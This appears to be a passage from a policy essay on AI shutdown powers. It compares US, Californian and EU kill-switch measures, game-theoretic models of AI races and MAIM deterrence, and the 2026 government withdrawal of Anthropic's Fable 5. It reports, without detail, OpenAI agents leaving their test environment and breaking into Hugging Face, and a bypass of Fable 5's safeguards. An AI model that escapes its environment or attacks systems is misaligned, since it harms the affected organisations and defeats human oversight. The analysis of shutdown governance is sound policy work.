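The bill might not cover an incident like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents began their attack during an internal test, using an unreleased model, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". But the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. An unreleased model could also be covered, because the bill defines a covered system by the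 cost of its computing rather than by whether customers can use it, and OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company because of its older products. A court could read the text either way, so Congress would do better to settle the point before passing the bill.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

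### What is in force and what is only proposed

Other American legislators want to require kill switches, and Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean among the proposals. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican Senator John Kennedy, would let the developer decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, which required every senator's consent, but Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Under the bill, a company would have a working switch but would still have the same reasons not to use it.

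The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power applies to development, it might not cover a system that customers already use.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from a hasty or vindictive official, but the model could keep running during the court case.

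On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told officials to study a kill switch but did not require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down. The new order also asked experts to consider having independent organisations check regularly that each switch worked (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

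The experts' recommendations, published on 16 November, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime. The experts would also cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That deadline would suit an emergency power much better than the federal bill's.

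Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had turned the plan into draft legislation by 23 November and wanted the state legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Congress might still override parts of it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better.

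The European Union has gone furthest in law. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026, including against American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), or €15 million if that is more. The Commission's authority does not extend to customers outside the European market.

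| Measure | Who could order a stop | Grounds | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer itself | The developer's judgement | Fast-track attempt failed |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House |
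| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Privately circulated draft |
| California's plan | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Draft legislation |

The United States therefore had no law written for shutting down AI systems, but the export-control order of June 2026 had shown that officials could use an older law for that purpose.

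### Who decides, and whether they can be trusted

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that calls for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is a fair complaint about the proposals as a group, since they disagree on who should decide, with choices ranging from a company to a cabinet secretary. It is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names an official and lists the possible measures. That bill's weak point is its grounds for action, because almost any malfunctioning AI system could be said to pursue a goal that nobody intended. Much would therefore depend on the Secretary's judgement.

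In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to deal quickly with a cyber intrusion. He thinks they would more probably misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. Officials do know less than the company about what its system is doing, so they might stop a harmless model that hospitals rely on, or stop the wrong one while an attack continued. This is a good argument for letting the company act first, as California's plan would, with the state stepping in only if the developer can't or won't contain the danger. The argument doesn't apply when the company knows about the danger and keeps the system running because stopping would cost too much.

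Senator Paul worried that an open-ended rule would burden ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt most such programs. But a prescription program built on a covered model would stop working if the model did, unless its makers had arranged a replacement.

Thierer also fears abuse. He thinks any government kill switch over a communications technology is "extraordinarily dangerous", and cites the constitutional right to free speech. Congress considered an emergency switch for the internet in 2010 and dropped the idea partly for this reason. An administration might use an AI switch to punish a company it disliked or to shut down a model because of its answers. Supporters of the bill can reply that the government found a way to stop Fable 5 without it. The bill would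 at least require a report to Congress, deadlines for an appeal and a measure in proportion to the danger. However, officials could still avoid those safeguards by using export controls instead.

Thierer's first objection about competition is that a legal minimum might become the most that anyone does, as companies meet the government's standard instead of "competing on safety". That could happen to a company that already takes more care than the law would require. But the law would make a company under pressure to cut corners do more than it otherwise would, and the race models suggest that rivalry creates this pressure.

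The second part is that "American law does not govern Chinese systems", so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. *Reason* compares AI with commercial drones, which China came to dominate while American companies waited years for approvals. But the drone rules delayed every product, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would require no approval before release. A company that serves a model from its own machines can already switch it off, so the direct cost of complying should be modest. Losing foreign customers may be a bigger problem, because some might avoid a service that the US Department of Homeland Security could cut off, much as Castro predicted that buyers would avoid chips with built-in switches.

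Mark Beall, a supporter of the bill whom Lieu's office quotes in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), argues the opposite: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may well trust a system more if they know someone can stop it. The comparison also implies a risk, because drivers with good brakes do go faster, and the model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that rivals with safer technology might too.

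### Asking a court to stop development

Other opponents of the race have gone to court under existing law. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

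If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop at once, so none would have to fear the other four. They would also be obeying a judge rather than making a private agreement, which would largely answer the complaint in the September antitrust suit. But an order against five American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. And because the nonprofits' suit is about further development, winning it would not necessarily switch off AI already in use.

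### Threatening a rival's data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for states to restrain one another without a court or a treaty. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

A state that builds superintelligence before anyone else may be able to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and harm them along with everyone else. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect.

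Rivals also have the means to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it, then use cyberattacks to spoil the model's training or damage the data centre's power supply. As a last resort, they could bomb the building. If the first state expects this response, it has little to gain from going ahead, and its rivals hold back for the same reason. In terms of the two-operator example, the threat of sabotage acts as a fine where no court can impose one.

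The trigger for an attack is a project that could give one state overwhelming power or escape everyone's control, especially one that uses AI to do AI research with little human help. States could keep using and improving ordinary AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff can be stable because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and because an attacker can start with something much milder than a missile strike. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and having each side make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project.

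Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. They contrast MAIM with plans for one state to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. They argue that MAIM, "if carefully maintained", can discourage dangerous projects and also prevent escalation. That condition matters because the main objections concern how hard the standoff would be to maintain.

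A state can't deter a project it can't recognise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Telling them apart would mean inspecting a rival's military and commercial secrets. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies and hackers to find that out, which is plausible while AI companies guard their secrets poorly. If those companies adopted the tighter security Aschenbrenner wants, rivals would find it harder to steal a model but also harder to tell whether they should be worried.

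The threshold for an attack is also hard to define. AI can take over AI research gradually, without any single event as obvious as a nuclear strike. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors. If that is enough to justify sabotage, American companies have already passed the threshold. If only complete automation counts, a rival would have to detect when humans stopped making any important contribution. States could agree on a clearer threshold in advance, as the case for MAIM requires, but that would mean negotiating much of the treaty that MAIM was meant to avoid.

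Karl Mueller, who takes the point of view of a state that wants to avoid such attacks, warns that a government might attack a harmless project because it wrongly thought its rival was close to a decisive advantage. Miles Brundage adds that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it feared losing its nuclear deterrent.

Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, partly because the victim may not know who did it. But Mueller notes that this uncertainty also undermines any threat to retaliate, so a state might attack more readily if it expected to escape blame. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that starting with a small attack gives leaders a chance to stop before a war, but that is true only if the victim understands that the attack was meant to be limited.

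Finally, a threatened state would protect itself. Mueller's suggestions for making an attack look pointless include hardening the infrastructure, hiding the facilities and making them more resilient. Spreading the computing over many sites would also help. The largest training runs are difficult to spread out, which favours MAIM for now, but a state that expected an attack would have good reason to pay for it. Mueller also suggests reassuring a nervous rival, for example through openness or shared technology, to give it less reason to attack.

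### Whether the threat reaches a system in use

MAIM suits a project in training better than a deployed system. The sabotage it threatens can delay a model that does not exist yet, and a long enough delay may remove the reason to race. Once a model is finished, its owner can keep copies of the weights in several places. After an attack, the owner can restart the model at smaller sites that are harder to find than the one where it was trained.

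The threat is also less believable against an ordinary deployed system. In the two-operator example, each system imposes an expected loss of 2 a year on the other operator. Suppose one operator could sabotage its rival's system and stop it for a year, but would lose 5 when the rival retaliated. Attacking would lose it more than it saved, and the rival knows this. If the rival were building something that threatened a loss of 50, the attack would be worthwhile. MAIM might therefore deter a reckless attempt at superintelligence while leaving states free to run systems that carry a smaller but steady risk.

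An AI system that was already attacking computers in other countries would be an exception, since those countries would have much more to gain from stopping it. They might still hesitate, because a company can train one model and serve another from the same data centre. An attack on the building could therefore cut off customers who had nothing to do with the danger, including some in the attacker's own country.

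The precautions states take against sabotage could also make their own systems harder to switch off. Spare power supplies, extra network connections and hidden copies help a model survive an attack. They would also help it keep running if its own government needed to shut it down quickly and had lost track of a copy.

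## Whether stopping alone is always the losing choice

A fine, a treaty or a threat of sabotage restrains a rival by giving it less to gain from continuing. How strong the measure has to be depends on what the rival would do without it, and people who disagree about halting AI often make different assumptions about the incentives rivals face.

Each side in a two-sided race can end up with one of four payoffs. Game theorists call them R (reward) if both sides stop, T (temptation) if it carries on while the other stops, P (punishment) if both carry on, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it stops alone. From best to worst, the order is T, R, P, S in a prisoner's dilemma and R, T, P, S in a stag hunt, so stopping alone comes last in both.

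### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common view that rivals would break any agreement to hold back. It argues that which game the rivals are playing depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

In the post's model, two sides can race to build superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control and both sides lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, both get 0.

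A side that carries on alone gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. If both carry on, the chances of gaining and losing W cancel out, which leaves each side an expected payoff of −qD. A side that stops alone loses W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q, so its expected payoff is −(1 − q)W − qD.

If the rival carries on, carrying on beats stopping by (1 − q)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain. If the rival stops, carrying on is better only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q is below q* = W/(W + D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it.

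If W is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. These are one side's payoffs on either side of it:

| Chance of disaster (q) | Both stop | Carry on alone | Both carry on | Stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a side that knew its rival had stopped would still gain 0.50 by continuing. At 20%, it would lose 1.00 by continuing, so it would stop too.

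The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety, who wrote that restraint could hold only if the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%". In the post's model, the threshold is 50% only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, arrives at a similar threshold. In its model, each country chooses between a normal pace and a hurried one. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country hurries, both lose c. Hurrying against an unhurried rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize, before subtracting c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is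 25%, the gain is 2. When c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 2, each will keep to the normal pace if the other does. The model doesn't include stopping, so it is more relevant to slowing down than to switching off.

### When stopping removes part of the danger

In both models, a side gains no safety by holding back alone. The August post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and Abraham and colleagues apply the full cost c even if only one country hurries. Those assumptions may suit a race to a single invention, but they fit less well for systems already in use, because each running system can do harm of its own.

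In an example with invented numbers, two sides each gain 10 a year from running an AI system. If one stops alone, it gives up that 10 and loses another 20 to its rival, in customers or military advantage. Every running system also causes expected harm of h to each side. If both run, each gets 10 − 2h. If one stops alone, it gets −20 − h and its rival gets 30 − h.

| Harm per system (h) | Both stop | Run alone | Both run | Stop alone |
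|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | −20 | −35 |
| 37.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −65 | −57.5 |

Each side gains 30 − h by running its system rather than stopping it, whatever the rival does. At h = 15 both sides run, although each would prefer that both stopped. At h = 37.5 each side stops even if the other keeps going, because ending the harm from its own system is worth more than everything it gives up. The rival's system harms it whether or not it stops.

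In this example, the sides go from a prisoner's dilemma to a game in which each stops without any assurance about the other, with no stag hunt in between. The example differs from the August model in whether stopping your own system removes part of the danger. If it doesn't, a side that stops alone gives up its advantage for nothing.

We can make the same change to the August model by assuming that each side's AI has an independent 20% chance of causing the disaster. If both sides carry on, the chance of disaster rises to 36% and each side's payoff falls to −3.24. Stopping alone still gives −2.60, so it is now the better choice. The post's author agreed in the comments that if the loser's AI were also dangerous, stopping could be best for each side whatever the other did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative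 risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since states in their model take fewer precautions when the loser's system matters as well as the winner's. But their model divides a fixed amount of danger between the two sides, so each side's precautions affect a smaller share of it. In the example above, a second system adds to the total danger, and stopping it removes the danger it added.

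Stopping alone reduces the danger more in some incidents than in others. Withdrawing Fable 5 may have done little, since weaker models could apparently find the same software flaws. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the agents were the danger, so stopping them would have helped regardless of what other companies were running.

### Stopping and starting again

A side that stops a running system can usually restart it, which also gives rivals a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues describe a strategy called a "grim trigger", in which each side holds back until the other cheats and then never holds back again. Under this strategy, with h = 15 in the illustration, a side that restarts its system while its rival's is off gains 15 in the first year. The rival then restarts too, and both lose 20 every year after that. Cheating leaves a side worse off overall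 if it values next year's payoff at more than about 43% of this year's.

A threat to restart an AI if a rival cheats works only if cheating would be noticed and neither side knows when the game will end. If both knew which year would be the last, each would cheat in that year. Neither would then have a reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the start. An AI that gave its owner a permanent lead would also end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when such a breakthrough is unlikely in any given round. A threat to restart a customer service or a cyber tool may therefore restrain a rival in ordinary competition, but it will do less to restrain a government that thinks superintelligence is a few months away.

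### Holding back while a rival races

The researcher Katja Grace made a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), four years before the August post. She starts with an arms race in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. She then supposes that building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each side loses 10. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, while each side gets 0 if neither builds. Each side therefore does best by copying the other.

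If the chance of destruction were high enough, nobody would want to build the AI even if a rival did. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain from it. Good information about the danger would then largely replace the need for an agreement.

Grace also built a more detailed spreadsheet model and found a case in which going slowly is best even against a reckless rival. In this case, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and an AI without safeguards has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe. A side that puts all its effort into safety gives up its even chance of winning, but the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work, which protects everyone more than winning carelessly would. Grace says these models are probably not very good. The result also depends on the rival using the research, so it supports moving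 staff from speed to safety more than just switching a system off.

A leader may also do better by pausing because it could still win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make it safe. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't put it out of the race.

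Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both paused, and that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −1. If luck plays a moderate role in the race, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a leader that pauses alone a 56% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is about 0.50, compared with 0.47 if it races. The laggard, however, gets 0.31 by racing against a paused leader and only 0.27 by pausing. The leader therefore pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the researchers call "subversion".

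The leader is only slightly better off stopping, and that advantage disappears if it thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than 15%. Two of the paper's seven contributors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the example shows that a side can be better off stopping alone even when it knows its rival won't stop.

### What the case for racing assumes

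*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the premises of people who want to race, including that governments act to survive and understand what superintelligence would do for military power. It warns that, besides the risks of war and loss of control, even an AI that obeyed its owners would give a small group overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

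Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is holding back or racing.

They also show how a government that fears disaster might still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. Building then looks safer. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would make not building the safer choice, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

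The argument is weaker if a government also wants wealth or dominance over its rivals, because it then has something to gain from racing alone that Katzke and Futerman leave out. They assume rather than prove that governments put survival first. Their argument also applies only to a project that could overturn the military balance, and they accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without starting that kind of race. Most systems in use in 2026 offer smaller advantages, so rivals would be less likely to go to war over them.

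### What rivals know about each other

Governments choose based on what they think their rivals can do, and they can be badly wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

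Reliable information might have prevented a race in that case, but in the same year it helped to start one. The launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race with its rivals.

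Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, and each has other possible explanations. In one simulation of bitter rivals, openness about capabilities stops making the race safer at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a state that leads by 0.2 after deducting its precautions wins about 77% of the time.

Announcing a halt is risky for the leader in a close and decisive race, because the news may encourage a rival that has nearly caught up.

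### Whose estimate, and whose gain

The threshold formula assumes that both sides accept the same value of q, but AI company leaders have given very different answers. According to the August post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, Amodei's and Musk's estimates are at or above the threshold, while Altman's and Hassabis's could be on either side of it.

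Researchers are divided at about the same point. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. They argue that concern is rising among governments too, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. But those examples predate September 2026, when President Trump called the alarm a hoax. According to the August post, Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but that doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

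Disagreement about the risk can ruin an agreement to stop, even if one side is very worried. Suppose one government thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and its rival thinks it is 5%. The rival will carry on whatever the worried government does. The worried government knows this, so it carries on too, because its expected loss is 1.80 if it does and 2.60 if it stops alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state takes more risk against a careless rival than against another careful one.

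The people who decide may also gain more from winning than their country does. A founder would suffer from a disaster like anyone else but would get a far larger share of the money and fame from success. One commenter on the August post adds that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save their own life. If such a leader values winning at 3 instead of 1 and still counts a disaster as a loss of 9, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Elections can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party trying to keep power may put short-term results ahead of the country's long-term interest.

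Even two leaders who agree that they are in a stag hunt have to trust each other. In the August model at q = 20%, a side that stops gains 1.00 if its rival stops too and loses 0.80 if it doesn't, so stopping is the better bet only if the side thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. At q = 11%, just above the threshold, it would have to be about 90% sure.

The confidence needed also depends on how bad it is to lose, although that doesn't appear in the formula for q*. If the harm from losing to the rival were 5 instead of 1, the confidence needed at q = 20% would rise from 44% to 71%. An official who dreads a Chinese victory could accept that the race is a stag hunt and still refuse to stop without very good verification.

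### Telling the games apart

The fact that companies and governments are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Someone watching could see what they were doing, but not whether it would win them anything. She wrote earlier in *Time* that the AI itself may win the AI race, so rushing could be the losing move.

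Watching two sides race doesn't reveal whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games each side carries on while the other does. A side's response after its rival has stopped and proved it would be better evidence. If it also stops, that points to a stag hunt. If it believes the proof but carries on to take the rival's customers, it either thinks the danger is small or values the gain more. Governments could get similar evidence before anyone stops by publicly offering to halt if a rival does the same. A rival that refused an offer it could check would show that it preferred to run alone. If it couldn't check the offer, its refusal might only reflect distrust.

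For systems already in use, researchers could also measure some payoffs directly. After an incident, they could test whether competitors' models can do the same damage, which would show how much danger one company's withdrawal removed. Sales records before and after a withdrawal would show how many customers left and how many came back. The expected harm from leaving a system on is much harder to estimate, because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened.

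## What companies did when a system had to be stopped

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 allows both measurements to be made roughly. Anthropic tested other companies' models for the same flaw, and payment records show some of what its customers did afterwards. Other companies also publicly halted some of their AI work or services in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular chatbot model, and later paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The driverless-taxi company Waymo took its cars off freeways.

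### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Amazon called administration officials on the Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) traces the order to a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.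 He also said the order had not needed review by other departments.

Amazon's role fits poorly with the argument that investors keep AI systems running, because Amazon stood to lose from a withdrawal as a shareholder and reseller. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

Several outlets reported that Anthropic was told in a phone call at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, hours before the written order, that it had 90 minutes to comply. Axios heard this from a source at Anthropic, and Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also relies on a source familiar with the company. Anthropic's public statement doesn't mention the call and says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's side says the company heard nothing earlier about a national security threat, but an official told Axios that the administration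 had spent hours that day trying to persuade it to withdraw the model. Either way, Anthropic left Fable 5 running until it received a formal order. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Its legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had said in published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. These doubts didn't delay the shutdown because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada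 sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw and argued that nobody had shown it any harmful result. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, had read Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem.

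Anthropic didn't believe that Fable 5 was dangerous, so its refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily doesn't show that it would keep a dangerous one running. But Anthropic would also have lost sales by withdrawing Fable 5. When an operator has sales at stake, both the operator and everyone else may find it hard to tell whether its technical objections are sound or just convenient.

### What it cost and where users went

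The order covered two models. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and all rival companies' models remained available. An administration official told Axios that the other models did not count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. For many customers, the stop meant moving to a slightly weaker model from the same company. That move could still take work, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to check their data-handling rules, validation procedures and promises to customers before rerouting tasks to a different model.

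Some users moved to MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model that nobody could withdraw. MiniMax was quick to advertise the model's open weights after the takedown. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by Kilo, reported that M3 had become the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter. Kilo sells a coding tool and access to such models, so it had a reason to promote them. Still, if government shutdowns lead customers to prefer systems that can't be shut down, each shutdown could make later ones less effective.

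Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Its annualised revenue, a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. OpenAI also grew quickly after releasing GPT-5.6 more widely in July. By late August, its annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion.

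It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's gains came from the June withdrawal. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on 12 July that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access", but he was complaining about Anthropic's own choice not to commit to keeping Fable 5 in its subscription plans. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what 70,000 businesses were spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors told Hammond that this was mainly because the model was expensive and older models could do most of the work, with political uncertainty a secondary reason.

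These figures suggest that a developer can lose its best model for 19 days and recover, at least when demand is growing this fast. They can't show what Fable 5 would have earned without the interruption, and they give little information about customers abroad. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, said that security leaders around the world were now wary of models that could disappear from the market. Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

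### Why the models came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before the safer one. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" in his letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

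Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 came on the same day. So OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, was under a similar restriction for part of the time that Fable 5 was off. The government had no rule covering both companies, but it reduced the advantage that either could gain from the other's absence by dealing with each separately.

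Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. The company had already built the classifier that blocked Amazon's method. It also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses promptly, provide computing power for government testing, and help write a common industry standard. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear how much safer the model had become.

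These terms gave the government more than a fix for one flaw. An executive order of 2 June had created a scheme for developers to show the government new models up to a month before release, but ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that it was voluntary. Kessler told Congress that after the June order, companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that path.

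Competition with China may have shortened the stop. Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, told ITPro that the United States "could not afford to limit access" for much longer, because a Chinese company had just launched a system similar to Mythos. Lutnick said that the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his formal reason, a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Knight was an outside observer, and nothing on the public record shows that officials would have kept the controls longer without a Chinese rival.

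### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

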